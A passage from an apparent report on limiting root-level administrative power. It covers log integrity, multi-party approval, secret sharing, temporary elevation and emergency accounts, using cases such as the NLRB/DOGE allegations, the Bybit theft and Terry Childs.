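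AWS signs the digests with a private key that its customers don't have. An administrator at the example company can delete a log file if it isn't locked, but she can't forge a digest to hide the deletion. When a colleague runs the validation command, it works backwards through the digests and lists any time range that it can't verify.

AWS also delivers a digest for an hour with no activity, which helps an investigator tell inactivity from a missing log. The company could have a system that the administrators don't control raise an alarm if no digest arrives for two hours. Some alarms would be false, because a service fault or a mistake in the bucket's settings can delay digests and make the chain look temporarily broken.

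In AWS's example, a customer turns validation off at noon on January 2 and back on at noon on January 10. AWS never creates digests for the log files delivered in between, so an administrator could edit those files without validation detecting the change. If the administrator stops logging instead, there may be no log files for that period, but the last digest can cover the command that stopped it, which gives an investigator a time and an account name.

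The first digest after a restart has no link to an earlier one, so an administrator who deleted everything from before the restart could make it look as though the company had only just begun logging. An auditor needs a separate record of when logging first started.

### Events that never reach the log

Locking, chaining and witnessing a log protects only the events that were recorded in it. CloudTrail, for example, doesn't log reads of individual files in S3 unless the customer turns this on. If the example company hadn't done so, the theft of the weights at 2:10 would have left no entry in CloudTrail, although the login reset would still be in the identity provider's log. Entra's Actor tokens left the same kind of gap in the logs.

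Administrators can also limit what a program sends to the log collector, or disconnect a machine from the collector before using that machine. The best defence is probably to compare logs from independent systems, as with issued and accepted tokens. A network log that shows 500 gigabytes leaving the storage service at 2:10 would be suspicious even if the storage log were empty. This comparison works only if different people control the two logs.

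The company's leaders can also weaken the log through the budget, because the company pays for the archive, the monitoring software and perhaps the witnesses. An executive who wants less scrutiny can approve a shorter retention period next year or let a contract end without using a super-administrator account. Keeping a locked file also depends on someone paying for the account that holds it. An outside organization with its own funding could keep a copy of the most important entries, which take up little space.

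Finally, somebody has to act on what the log shows. Validation on AWS happens only when a person or a scheduled program runs it. If the alert goes only to the four super-administrators, the one who copied the weights can tell the other three that a fault caused it. The alert should also go to someone outside the group who has the authority to demand an explanation.

### The Labor Relations Board disclosure

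An unresolved dispute at the US National Labor Relations Board shows how hard it is to investigate the use of root power when logs are missing. The Board is a small federal agency that handles complaints about unfair labor practices. Daniel Berulis, who worked on the Board's cloud systems, made allegations about staff from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative, in Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025).

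Berulis alleged in a sworn declaration that DOGE staff were to receive "tenant owner" accounts, with almost unrestricted power to read, copy and alter the Board's data. His description resembles Azure ownership at the root scope, though "tenant owner" isn't the name of a standard Microsoft role. He said an assistant chief information officer told him on March 3, 2025 about an instruction to make no logs or records of the accounts created for DOGE. The Board had more limited roles for auditors, but Berulis said that using them instead was not open to discussion.

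The declaration mentions only records of the accounts, but news reports describe a broader request. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the accounts were to be exempt from network logging. NPR's *A whistleblower's disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025), which also drew on internal communications, reported that DOGE staff asked for their activities not to be logged. If the request was limited to records of the accounts, ordinary logs could still have captured what the accounts did, though investigators might not have known whose accounts they were.

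Berulis said he later found a gap in the records, a network monitoring tool switched off and signs that about 10 gigabytes of data had left. He couldn't establish which files had gone, and wrote that the missing logs and disabled tools made definitive proof impossible. He acknowledged that the Board had too many generic administrator accounts without proper audits and lacked advanced tools for detecting insider threats. The gaps could therefore result from concealment, poor logging or both.

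The Board denied the central claim. Its spokesperson told NPR that DOGE had neither requested nor received access to the Board's systems, and that an internal investigation had "determined that no breach of agency systems occurred." A White House spokesperson said that DOGE's staff had been "extremely public and transparent," but her published statement didn't address the logging allegation. The Board's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, had opened an investigation by mid-May 2025.

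The NLRB Office of Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) gives some support to the explanation that logging was poor. The audit covers the period of the alleged events but didn't examine Berulis's allegations. It rated the Board's security program "effective" overall, but found that the Board had missed its annual review of privileged accounts and hadn't reached the event-logging standards that federal agencies were supposed to meet in 2023.

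*Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, covers only April 16 to July 25, 2025, a period that began after Berulis's disclosure. Board officials told GAO that DOGE first contacted them on April 15. GAO checked the sign-in logs for two DOGE staff members' main accounts and found no logins to either during the review period. It left the events of March to the Inspector General, so its findings neither support nor refute what Berulis alleged.

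GAO also couldn't verify how much access the two had received, because the Board had deleted their accounts for individual systems before GAO asked to see them. Wired's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026) interpreted this as the loss of records showing what data DOGE had accessed and when. That goes further than GAO's report, since GAO still had the sign-in logs of the main accounts needed to reach those systems. The deletion removed evidence of what the staff could have done, though deleting old accounts is normal practice.

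The Inspector General's investigation was still open in July 2026, according to Wired. The NLRB Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) listed the recommendations on logging and privileged accounts as outstanding. In December 2025, the Board accepted a proposed $600,000 cut to the Inspector General's budget, against a request for $2.3 million. The Inspector General objected that the office could not maintain sufficient oversight with the cut, but reported no attempt by the Board to use the budget to interfere with its independence.

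## Requiring several people to approve root-level actions

A company learns about an action from logs and alerts after it has happened. Multi-party authorization, a rule that an action needs the approval of two or more people, can prevent it. If the example company had required a second approval for every login reset, the super-administrator who wanted to frame the engineer would have had to find an accomplice or deceive a colleague. After the Stryker attack, CISA recommended such a rule for device wipes. A company can also apply it to copying model weights or granting temporary permissions.

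In most products, software enforces the rule by holding a request until enough people approve it. The software can carry out the action at any time, and only its settings make it wait. The software's administrator may therefore be able to turn the rule off, appoint a friendly approver, or approve requests under somebody else's name.

Cryptography can enforce the rule more strictly. The action requires a secret key, which the company divides among several people so that one person's part is useless alone. An administrator cannot make up for the missing parts by changing a setting. This works only for actions that need a key, such as signing a token or decrypting a backup. Adding an engineer to a group only changes a database entry, and a database administrator can do that without a key unless the systems that rely on the entry check it for a signature.

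### Splitting a key into shares

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret so that a chosen number of people can recover it together, while any smaller group learns nothing about it. The simplest version uses the fact that it takes two points to determine a line.

Suppose the example company wants any two of three employees to be able to recover the secret number 7. It does the arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11, so 13 becomes 2. It picks a random slope from 0 to 10, in this case 3, and gets the line

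f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11)

The secret is the line's value at x = 0. Each employee gets the value at a different point:

- The first share is f(1) = 10.
- The second is f(2) = 13, which becomes 2.
- The third is f(3) = 16, which becomes 5.

The company then erases the secret and the slope. Any two employees can work them out again:

| Shares | Slope | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
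| Second and third | 5 − 2 = 3 | 2 − (2 × 3) = −4, which is 7 modulo 11 |
| First and third | 5 − 10 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11, over two steps, so 3 per step | 10 − 3 = 7 |

An employee who has only the first share knows that the secret plus the slope equals 10. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 10, or 1 with a slope of 9, and so on. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the company chose the slope at random, so all eleven are still equally likely and a faster computer would not help. With only eleven possibilities the employee could guess, so real systems use enormous numbers.

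Requiring more people takes a curve with more bends. If k people must cooperate, the company uses

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p)

where s is the secret, the a's are random numbers and p is a prime number larger than both the secret and the number of shares. Any k points determine this curve, and k − 1 points reveal nothing about s.

The scheme is vulnerable when a machine combines the shares. A super-administrator who controls that machine could copy the complete key the first time two employees use it, and would never need them again. Whoever creates the shares also sees the whole key.

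### Signing without assembling the key

Threshold signatures let a group sign without reassembling the private key. Each person uses their share of the key to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into a signature that anyone can check with an ordinary public key.

A toy version shows why this is possible. For the first two shares above, the secret equals 2f(1) − f(2), since 20 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. Suppose signing a message meant multiplying it by the secret, again modulo 11. Signing the message 4 with the complete secret gives 4 × 7 = 28, which becomes 6. With only their shares, the first employee computes 4 × 10 = 40, which becomes 7, and the second computes 4 × 2 = 8. Combining these results in the same way as the shares gives (2 × 7) − 8 = 6, which is the same signature, and neither employee has revealed a share.

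Multiplication would be useless as a real signature, because anyone who saw the message and the signature could divide the signature by the message to get the key. Real schemes use operations that nobody knows how to reverse in practice. The participants can also generate their shares jointly, so the complete key never exists anywhere.

The example company could have three servers under different administrators sign its login tokens this way. An intruder on one server could not forge a token alone. But each server would have to check for itself that the login took place. Otherwise, an intruder could forge a token by sending the same false request to two of them.

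### Google Workspace's approvals

Google enforces multi-party approval in software. Google's *Protect sensitive admin actions with multi-party approvals* (2024) announced the feature in April 2024 for six settings, including two-step verification and account recovery. Google extended it to domain-wide delegation later that year. Google's *Introducing more granular controls for multi-party approvals for sensitive admin actions* (2025) describes an update that lets customers choose which settings need approval and lets super admins appoint other administrators as approvers. In December 2025, Google (2025) extended the feature to exports from Google Vault, which administrators use to search and export employees' data.

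The feature is off by default and requires at least two super admins. An approver sees who made the request, the current setting and the proposed one. If the approver agrees, the change takes effect automatically. If nobody responds within three days, the request expires.

The rule has gaps even when it is on. Vault exports requested through Google's API need no approval. Any super admin can turn the rule off entirely, and the instructions in Google's *Multi-party approval for sensitive actions* include no approval step for doing so. Google's list of protected actions also does not include appointing a super admin. One dishonest super admin could therefore probably turn off the rule or create an extra approver.

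The feature therefore limits lesser administrators, who can't change it, but for super admins it is mostly a safeguard against mistakes. It should also slow down anyone who steals a super admin account, because they would have to take an extra step that colleagues could notice.

### AWS's approval teams

AWS launched multi-party approval in June 2025, starting with backups. AWS (2025) describes it as a way to stop one person from making changes alone. Nothing needs approval until a company creates a team of approvers and attaches it to a resource. AWS's *Multi-party approval* (2025), a draft guide for its European cloud, requires at least three people on a team and at least two approvals. Requests expire after 24 hours, and an approver who doesn't respond is counted as refusing.

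AWS protects the list of approvers much better than Google does. AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* describes the team as "self-protecting" once everyone invited has joined. An administrator then needs the team's approval to replace a member, lower the number of required approvals or delete the team. Detaching the team from a backup vault can also require approval.

Somebody still has to administer the approvers' logins. Until February 2026, an administrator of IAM Identity Center could get around the rule by resetting approvers' credentials and voting as them. AWS (2026) responded by emailing each approver a six-digit code that they must enter to vote. This works only if the administrator can't read or redirect the email. AWS also strongly recommends an external identity provider, so that the people who run Identity Center don't control the approvers' passwords. At the example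 company, the four super-administrators would then control the approvers' logins, and they may control the company's email too.

According to AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?*, the feature covers operations in only two services. One is AWS Backup, where a team can approve access to backups from a new account after an attack on the main one. The other is Payment Cryptography, which manages keys for card payments and which AWS (2026) added in April. The feature doesn't cover detaching a service control policy or creating an administrator, so the management account can still do both without a team's approval.

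An approval team can also become unable to approve requests if its members leave or lose their accounts. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) describes test votes that administrators can run to find approvers who don't respond. If too few active approvers remain, the customer can send AWS Support a new list, and AWS decides whether to restore the team. AWS's staff therefore have to distinguish a customer who is locked out from someone trying to replace the approvers.

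### HashiCorp Vault's quorum

HashiCorp Vault (unrelated to Google Vault) encrypts and stores the passwords and keys that a company's programs need. According to HashiCorp's *operator init*, decrypting the data depends on a root key that Vault splits into shares. By default there are five shares, and any three people with one share each can reconstruct the key. They have to do this whenever Vault restarts, so someone who steals its disk gets only encrypted data.

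Vault also has root tokens, which allow every action in the system. Setting up Vault creates one, and HashiCorp advises customers to revoke it once setup is finished. HashiCorp's *operator generate-root* explains that creating another requires a quorum of share holders. Replacing the shares also requires a quorum, so an administrator can't issue a new set alone.

While Vault is running, however, the root key is in the machine's memory, and the check on new root tokens is ordinary software, so someone who controls the machine may be able to bypass it. The quorum also doesn't restrict an administrator who can rewrite Vault's access policies, because that person has root power without a root token.

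Many companies have a cloud service unlock Vault automatically after a restart, so that they don't need three people to do it at night. HashiCorp's *Generate root token* says that in this setup, share holders use recovery keys to approve a new root token. Recovery keys can't decrypt Vault's data. The cloud service handles decryption, so the protection against a stolen disk depends on whoever administers that service.

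### The key ceremonies for the DNS root

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into network addresses. Digital signatures let software check that nobody has altered the answers. Each level of the system vouches for the keys of the level below, and the chain starts with one key at the root. ICANN, the nonprofit organization that coordinates the system, has its affiliate PTI look after that key. PTI usually uses it only four times a year, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*. (IANA is the name of the registry service that PTI runs.)

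PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people to reach and activate the key:

- A ceremony administrator and an internal witness open the secure room.
- Two safe controllers, one from each of two pairs, open the safes.
- Three of seven "crypto officers" unlock deposit boxes that contain the cards for activating the key.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the crypto officers to come from separate organizations unconnected with PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that signs the root's everyday records. The policy also gives every card the same PIN and publishes it, so the security comes from the locks, the cards and the people watching. According to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), written by a community representative at the ceremonies, the key stays in hardware security modules that never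 connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering.

The device holds the complete key, so this is not a threshold signature. PTI uses secret sharing for recovery. If the devices fail, five of seven outsiders must combine their shares before PTI can restore the key from a backup.

A committee of PTI and ICANN representatives, not the outsiders, can amend the rules, and it doesn't have to give notice if it considers the change minor. An outsider who objected could refuse to attend a ceremony, though PTI's policy requires emergency procedures for when too few outsiders are available.

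The arrangement can handle major changes, but slowly. PTI generated a new root key in April 2024 and began signing with it on October 11, 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) reports that ICANN declared the switch complete as planned, while it assessed reports that some systems had been affected. In an emergency, PTI aims to publish a temporary replacement key within 48 hours, but an AI developer whose weights were being copied would need to act much faster.

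| System | What needs approval | Default | Who changes the approvers | Who can remove the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace | Selected settings, delegation and Vault exports | Off | Super admins | Any super admin |
| AWS | Some backup operations and changes to trusted payment certificates | Off until the company sets up a team | The team, or AWS Support if the team can't act | The team |
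| HashiCorp Vault | Decrypting the data after a restart, and creating a root token | On, with three of five shares | A quorum of share holders | Nobody through a setting, but whoever controls the machine may bypass the token check |
| DNS root | Every use of the root key | On | PTI's security staff, within the policy | The committee of PTI and ICANN representatives |

### How much a second approver helps

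Suppose that an action needs two of three approvers, and that each has a 1 percent chance of being compromised in a given year. If these events are independent, the chance that at least two approvers are compromised is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.000298

where p = 0.01. That is about 0.03 percent, compared with 1 percent for a single approver, so the rule makes a successful attack more than 30 times less likely.

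Now add a 0.5 percent chance that something compromises all three at once, such as an order from a shared superior or a flaw in the laptops they all use. With c as the chance of this common cause, the total becomes

c + (1 − c)(3p²(1 − p) + p³) ≈ 0.0053

The risk rises from 0.03 percent to 0.53 percent, almost entirely because of the common cause. More approvers barely reduce it:

| Rule | Independent failures only | With a 0.5% common cause |
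|---|---|---|
| One approver | 1% | 1.5% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.53% |
| Three of five | 0.001% | 0.50% |

These rates are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the common cause is much more likely than several separate failures. Reducing the chance of the common cause to 0.1 percent would cut the risk for two of three approvers to 0.13 percent, a far larger improvement than adding two more people would bring. At the example company, the first step would be to stop the same help desk from resetting all three approvers' logins.

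PTI's own estimate has this problem. It puts the chance that a dishonest group could use or restore the root key below one in a million, assuming that 5 percent of PTI's trusted people are dishonest. The calculation is binomial, so it treats each person's honesty as independent of everyone else's. On that assumption, the chance of at least three dishonest officers among seven is about 0.38 percent. The chance that each pair of safe controllers includes at least one dishonest person is about 1 percent. The group would also need a dishonest administrator and a dishonest witness, which makes the total chance much lower.

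But the administrator, the witness and the safe controllers can all be ICANN or PTI staff. If they all obeyed an order from above, only the 0.38 percent chance would remain, about one in 270. Most of the remaining protection would come from the officers' independence from ICANN.

Requiring more approvals also makes legitimate work more likely to be delayed. If each of three approvers is unreachable 10 percent of the time, a request that needs two of them gets stuck 2.8 percent of the time, and one that needs all three gets stuck 27 percent of the time. AWS recommends requiring fewer approvals than the team has members.

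### The Bybit theft

The largest known cryptocurrency theft got past a rule that required three approvals. On February 21, 2025, thieves took $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. The money was in a wallet, made by a company called Safe, that moved funds only after enough authorized people had signed. Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) reports that the transaction that enabled the theft had valid signatures from three of six signers, and attributes the attack to North Korean hackers.

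The signers gave the attackers control of a Bybit wallet, as NCC Group's *In-depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack* explains. They thought they were approving a routine transfer between the company's own wallets. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, signed last. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he said that everyone's screen had shown the correct address.

CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability* reports that later investigations found the attackers had compromised a Safe developer's machine, then altered the code of the web page where customers reviewed transactions. On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) had suggested that the attackers compromised several signers' devices.

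The signatures were genuine, but one intrusion at a supplier had misled all the signers at once. The calculation that assumes independence leaves out this kind of common cause. Three more signers using the same page would probably have approved the transaction too.

A better protection is for approvers to check the exact data they are signing, on a separate device with software from another supplier. At the example company, someone approving a change to the deployment pipeline should read the code that will run, because the requester's summary could be false. The approval should also include the code's hash, and the pipeline should refuse any code whose hash differs. Otherwise, the requester could get approval for a harmless version and then replace it with a harmful one.

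### Approvers who don't look or can't refuse

An approver who gets 200 legitimate requests a month may start approving them out of habit, without reading them, and would then approve a malicious one too. Roger Grimes, formerly of Microsoft, recalls that resetting an employee's password there required approval from the employee's boss, who only had to click "Yes" in an email (Grimes, in *Google’s Multi-Party Approval Process Is Great, but Not Unphishable*). A busy manager could easily do that without calling the employee to check.

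Two inattentive approvers can be a weaker check than one careful approver. If each independently catches 30 percent of improper requests and both must approve, 49 percent of improper requests still get through. The company could measure how often its approvers catch improper requests by occasionally sending them a fake one and counting the refusals. AWS's test votes check only whether approvers are available to respond. Limiting the rule to a few dangerous actions should also help, because requests would be rare enough for approvers to pay attention to each one.

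Even careful approvers may give in to pressure. Grimes argues that a caller convincingly posing as a chief executive who is angry about being locked out during a big deal can persuade two administrators almost as easily as one. Calling the executive back on a known number exposes an impostor, but it doesn't help when the order really came from the executive, as the SEC alleged happened at FTX.

For that case, at least one approver should be someone the executive can't dismiss, such as a person who answers to the board or to an outside organization. The DNS root does this with its crypto officers. It would be harder at an AI developer, because an outsider would have to be available even at midnight and understand why an engineer wants to change a cluster's access rules. A self-protecting team also helps, because an executive can't just order an administrator to replace a member who refuses.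 But the executive might dismiss enough approvers to leave the team unable to vote, then ask AWS Support to accept a new list.

### The NSA's two-person rule

In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large collection of the agency's secret documents. That June, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that the agency was working on a two-person rule for system administrators. He later described applying the rule to server rooms and to copying data onto removable media. He also planned to cut the number of system administrators by about 90 percent.

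The public evidence on how the NSA carried this out comes mainly from government inspectors. In a 2016 audit, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA had not consistently locked its server racks or fully deployed technology to monitor privileged users. In 2018, the NSA's own inspector general reported that the agency had not properly implemented two-person access controls for data centers and equipment rooms, five years after Alexander announced the rule. Much of the detail is classified, so outsiders can't tell how many rooms were affected or whether anyone exploited the lapses.

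## Temporary elevation and emergency accounts

Besides specifying who must approve an action, a company can limit how long anyone has the power to take it. Under just-in-time elevation, an account receives a permission on request, and the permission expires after a limited period. The goal is zero standing privilege, which means that no account holds powerful permissions when nobody is using them.

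Vendors disagree about what counts as zero standing privilege. According to CrowdStrike, a security company, an engineer who is merely eligible to become an administrator has no standing privilege. Flaster (2024), in *Zero Standing Privileges (ZSP)*, sets a stricter test, under which the system must create permissions when someone needs them and delete them afterwards. Most products only lend people a role that always exists, so an intruder who controls the identity provider can use the role without making a request. Flaster was writing for CyberArk, which competes with those products, but the objection is sound. It also applies to the stricter design, because the program that creates the permissions needs standing power to do so.

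The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, wants just-in-time access to be a standard control. CISA's security baseline already bars permanent active assignments to Entra's most powerful roles, and CISA's *BOD 25-01* applies that baseline to US federal civilian agencies.

### One elevation, step by step

Suppose the example company uses Entra, and one of its four super-administrators needs to repair a login rule. Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management takes her through five stages:

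1. **Eligible.** She may ask for the Global Administrator role, but her account can't use it yet.
2. **Requested.** She chooses a duration and gives a reason. The company sets the maximum duration, Microsoft allowing anything from one to 24 hours. The company can also ask for a support ticket number, though Entra doesn't check that the ticket exists.
3. **Approved.** If the role needs approval, the approvers have 24 hours to respond, and the first response decides the matter. According to Microsoft, she can't approve her own request, and a program's account can't approve anyone's.
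4. **Active.** Entra adds the role to her account within seconds and notifies the company's other top administrators, who can remove it early.
5. **Expired.** Entra removes the role within seconds of the deadline. Microsoft warns that an application may remember her old status and keep letting her in.

While the role is active, she has the same access as a permanent Global Administrator. If she uses the hour to give herself access to Azure, she keeps that access after the role expires, as ADSecurity warned.

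The approval stage is optional, but Microsoft notes that without it, a thief with an eligible administrator's credentials could obtain the role almost instantly. Requiring a second login factor may not help, because Entra can skip that check if the user passed one earlier in the session. CISA's baseline requires both approval and an alert for every activation of the Global Administrator role.

### How much exposure elevation removes

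One way to measure the gain is to add up how many of the week's 168 hours each account holds root power.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Account-hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Ten permanent administrators | 10 × 168 | 1,680 |
| Ten eligible administrators, each elevated twice for one hour | 10 × 2 × 1 | 20 |
| The same ten, plus two permanent emergency accounts | 20 + (2 × 168) | 356 |

Temporary elevation alone removes almost 99 percent of the exposure. The reduction falls to 79 percent if the company keeps two emergency accounts, which have root power and are rarely used because they are meant for when normal administration fails. Those two accounts make up 94 percent of the remaining exposure. The example company's deployment pipeline would add another 168 hours a week, since its account can assign roles at any time. CISA exempts some accounts that programs use from its ban on permanent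 roles, because a program can't go through the activation steps.

These hours are not equally dangerous. An emergency account whose only key is in a safe is harder to steal than an account whose owner uses it every day. The figure of 20 hours may also be too low. If a thief can activate the role without approval, they can get root power at any time, so the exposure to that attack is still 1,680 hours.

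A short elevation can also have lasting effects, because an hour is plenty of time for an intruder to set up continued access. Microsoft lists several ways for an intruder who has become Global Administrator to stay in a tenant, including creating new privileged accounts and exempting them from the login rules.

### Who sets the time limit

Whoever sets the rules for temporary elevation still holds root power. In Entra, a Privileged Role Administrator can remove the approval requirement or choose a friend as approver. Tenable's *5.3.5 (L1) Ensure approval is required for Privileged Role Administrator activation* therefore recommends requiring approval for that role too. Two lesser roles, Conditional Access Administrator and Security Administrator, can remove login conditions a company has attached to activation.

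A top administrator can also assign a role directly, without using the elevation system. CISA forbids agencies to do this because it bypasses the approvals and monitoring, but a dishonest administrator could ignore the ban.

Whoever runs the service that grants the roles also has root power. Microsoft runs Privileged Identity Management, so it has this power there. If the example company bought a separate elevation product, anyone who controlled that product's account would also have root power.

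### Google's substitute for direct access

Companies can also give engineers fewer reasons to request elevation. Under Google's Zero Touch Prod, every change to production systems, which run the company's live services, must come from automation, pass a software check beforehand or go through an audited emergency route. Czapiński and Wolafka (2019), in *Zero Touch Prod*, presented it as a defence against typing errors, tests accidentally run on live systems and malicious insiders. Google estimates that it could have prevented or reduced about 13 percent of the outages the company evaluated.

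Google engineers send administrative commands to a program called a safe proxy. When an engineer tries to stop a job on Borg, the company's cluster manager, the proxy logs her command, checks that she belongs to the right group and waits for a member of a second group to approve. It then runs the command and sends her the result. Except in emergencies, the servers reject administrative commands that don't come through the proxy. Google can let harmless commands, such as listing how much capacity is in use, run without approval.

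For work that the proxies can't handle, engineers request temporary membership in a role, usually for less than a day. Google (2024) requires a second person's approval for access to its most critical services, even in an emergency. The only exception is when Google has locked itself out. One person can then connect to a machine alone, using keys kept offline on tamper-resistant hardware, and Google records the whole session.

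The proxy creates a new target, and Google acknowledges that an attacker could take over the central machine and that a mistake in its access policy could cause errors. Google also requires peer review before important software or settings reach production, which makes it harder for one of the proxy's maintainers to weaken it secretly. These are Google's descriptions of its own systems, but the exception for lockouts is credible partly because it is unflattering. Google has far more security engineers than most AI developers, and it still decided that it needed a way for one person to get in alone.

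### Why companies keep emergency accounts

Microsoft advises every organization to create at least two emergency accounts with permanent Global Administrator rights. They are useful if an outside identity provider fails, if every administrator's login device is unavailable, or if the last person with the top role leaves.

Elevation can itself cause a lockout. Microsoft documents one that occurs when three conditions hold together:

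- Every Global Administrator and Privileged Role Administrator is eligible, but none is active.
- Activation requires approval.
- The company has not chosen any approvers.

Without chosen approvers, Entra gives the job to whichever top administrators are active, and there are none.

A company could run into similar trouble when someone leaves. Suppose three of the example company's four super-administrators are eligible for the role and the fourth holds it permanently. Nobody has chosen approvers, so she handles every request. When she leaves, the company disables her account in the office directory that Entra copies. Entra prevents anyone from deleting its last Global Administrator account, but it can't stop the office directory from disabling that account. The other three can still submit requests, but nobody can approve them, so each request expires after 24 hours.

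Tenable's *5.3.4 (L1) Ensure approval is required for Global Administrator role activation* recommends at least two approvers and an emergency account to prevent this. The approvers don't need an administrator role, so the company can choose people outside the group of four.

Without a working emergency account, a locked-out company depends on its provider. Kareem (2026) asked for help on Microsoft's support forum after losing access to a tenant where no other Global Administrator could log in. A forum moderator referred the case to Microsoft's Data Protection team.

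Emergency accounts also help when software fails on a large scale. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows machines, and Flaster reports that many organizations used such accounts to recover.

### Storing, splitting and testing them

An emergency account has to work when other systems have failed, so Microsoft tells customers to exempt it from login rules that could block it. The account should exist only in Entra and use a different login method from the everyday administrator accounts, preferably a hardware key, and its credentials must not expire. Because fewer software rules protect the account, its security depends heavily on where the company keeps the key.

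Microsoft recommends keeping the credentials for emergency accounts in fireproof safes in separate locations. A company can go further and split a login, for example by giving one person the hardware key and another its PIN. Using the account would then require both people, so it would be unusable if either lost their part or couldn't be reached.

Microsoft advises against linking emergency accounts to individuals, so that several administrators can access them, but it also accepts personal emergency accounts because they make people more accountable. The log for a shared account shows only that somebody used it, so an investigator would need the safe's access records or a camera recording to find out who.

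Customers should test the accounts at least every 90 days, and after relevant staff leave or change jobs. A test should include logging in, performing an administrative task and confirming that the alarm goes off. Microsoft also recommends changing the safe's combination when someone who knew it leaves.

Any login to an emergency account should trigger an alert, and someone should then review whether it was a drill, a real emergency or misuse. In the setup Microsoft describes, Azure searches the login records at intervals. If the search ran every 15 minutes, a dishonest user of the account might have time to give himself access to Azure and delete the alert. Sending the login records to a system that Global Administrators can't control would make this harder.

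### Giving emergency rights to a program

As a further backup, some administrators want to give a program's account Global Administrator rights. *Service Principal as a 'Plan B' emergency access break-glass account*, a blog post by a Microsoft employee writing in a personal capacity, reports a poll on the idea. Of 817 votes, 20 percent were in favour, 40 percent were against and 40 percent were "maybe". The voters were the author's followers on social media and others who happened to see the poll, so the result is weak evidence of what administrators in general think.

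The main argument for using a program for emergency access is that Entra's login rules for people don't apply to programs. A badly written rule can lock out every human user, including the emergency accounts unless they were exempted. Two respondents said they had used a program's permissions to get back into locked tenants. Service companies that manage hundreds of customers' tenants also find it hard to store hardware keys for each one.

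Opponents replied that a program can't give a second login factor as a person does, and that many companies already manage programs' credentials badly. Their strongest objection was that other administrators would gain root power. Entra's Application Administrators can add new credentials to a program's account, so any of them could log in as the emergency program without opening the safe.

The author favours the idea for free and test tenants, whose owners may be unable to prove ownership to Microsoft, and is undecided about large customers with their own Microsoft support teams. An AI developer would probably be in the second group. If it adopted the idea, it would add several hidden super-administrators to guard against a mistake that regular tests of its ordinary emergency accounts should catch. One respondent suggested that Microsoft build a dedicated recovery account that required several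 hardware keys and was automatically exempt from the login rules. Such an account would remove the main reason for using a program.

### The administrator who withheld access

San Francisco had the opposite problem in 2008, when Terry Childs, the city's principal network engineer, was the only person with administrative access to its main new network and refused to share it. According to the California Court of Appeal's *P. v. Childs* (2013), two engineers originally had the password, but by spring 2007 Childs had changed it and would not give his colleague the new one.

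His manager knew by May 2007 but chose not to confront him, fearing that he would become less productive. When Childs took extended leave, he gave the manager a sealed envelope that he said contained the passwords. The manager returned it unopened to show that he hadn't used them, so the city never found out whether its emergency access worked. The manager also assumed that a new administrator could use the equipment's password recovery feature, but Childs had disabled it on many devices and set up the central ones to lose their settings if anyone restarted them.

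On July 9, 2008, managers told Childs they were reassigning him and asked for the passwords. He gave them false ones. The city remained locked out until July 21, when he gave the correct ones to the mayor, Gavin Newsom. The network kept running, but the city couldn't repair or change it, or remove Childs as its administrator. It postponed maintenance on a building's power supply because an outage could have erased the network's settings. The city spent $646,000 on outside consultants and another $220,000 worth of staff time on regaining access.

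A jury convicted Childs of disrupting or denying computer services. The court sentenced him to four years in prison and ordered him to repay nearly $1.5 million. He had argued that his managers were careless about security and unqualified to have the passwords, and that nobody had lost service. The appeal court upheld the conviction. Courthouse News quotes its finding that no reasonable person in his position would have thought he had permission to refuse.

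Childs's worries had some basis. The managers had asked for the passwords while other people listened on a speakerphone, which three experts at the trial called unwise. According to CIO's *Sorting out the facts in the Terry Childs case*, prosecutors later put passwords for the city's remote-access service into public court records. The city had to change them, which locked users out until they updated their settings. Loyola University Chicago's *Terry Childs* adds that the legal definition of the offence could cover much of a network administrator's daily work. None of this justified leaving the city dependent on one person, and Childs had himself exposed confidential details of the network by filing its design with the copyright office.

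### Misuse against lockout

San Francisco could have avoided the lockout by giving a second engineer access, but that engineer could have misused it. The table illustrates this tradeoff with invented rates for a company that needs an emergency account once every ten years on average. Each keyholder is unreachable 5 percent of the time and has a 0.5 percent chance of misusing the account in a given year. These events are assumed to be independent.

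| Emergency accounts | Chance of a lockout in a year | Chance of misuse in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One, with one keyholder | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Two, with one keyholder each | 0.025% | 1.0% |
| Three, with one keyholder each | 0.001% | 1.5% |
| Two, each split between two people | 0.095% | 0.005% |

A second account greatly reduces the chance of a lockout. A third adds as much risk of misuse as the second did but reduces lockout risk only slightly, because little remains. Splitting two accounts among four people keeps both risks low, though it protects less well against lockout if a single fault, such as a bad login rule, can block both accounts.

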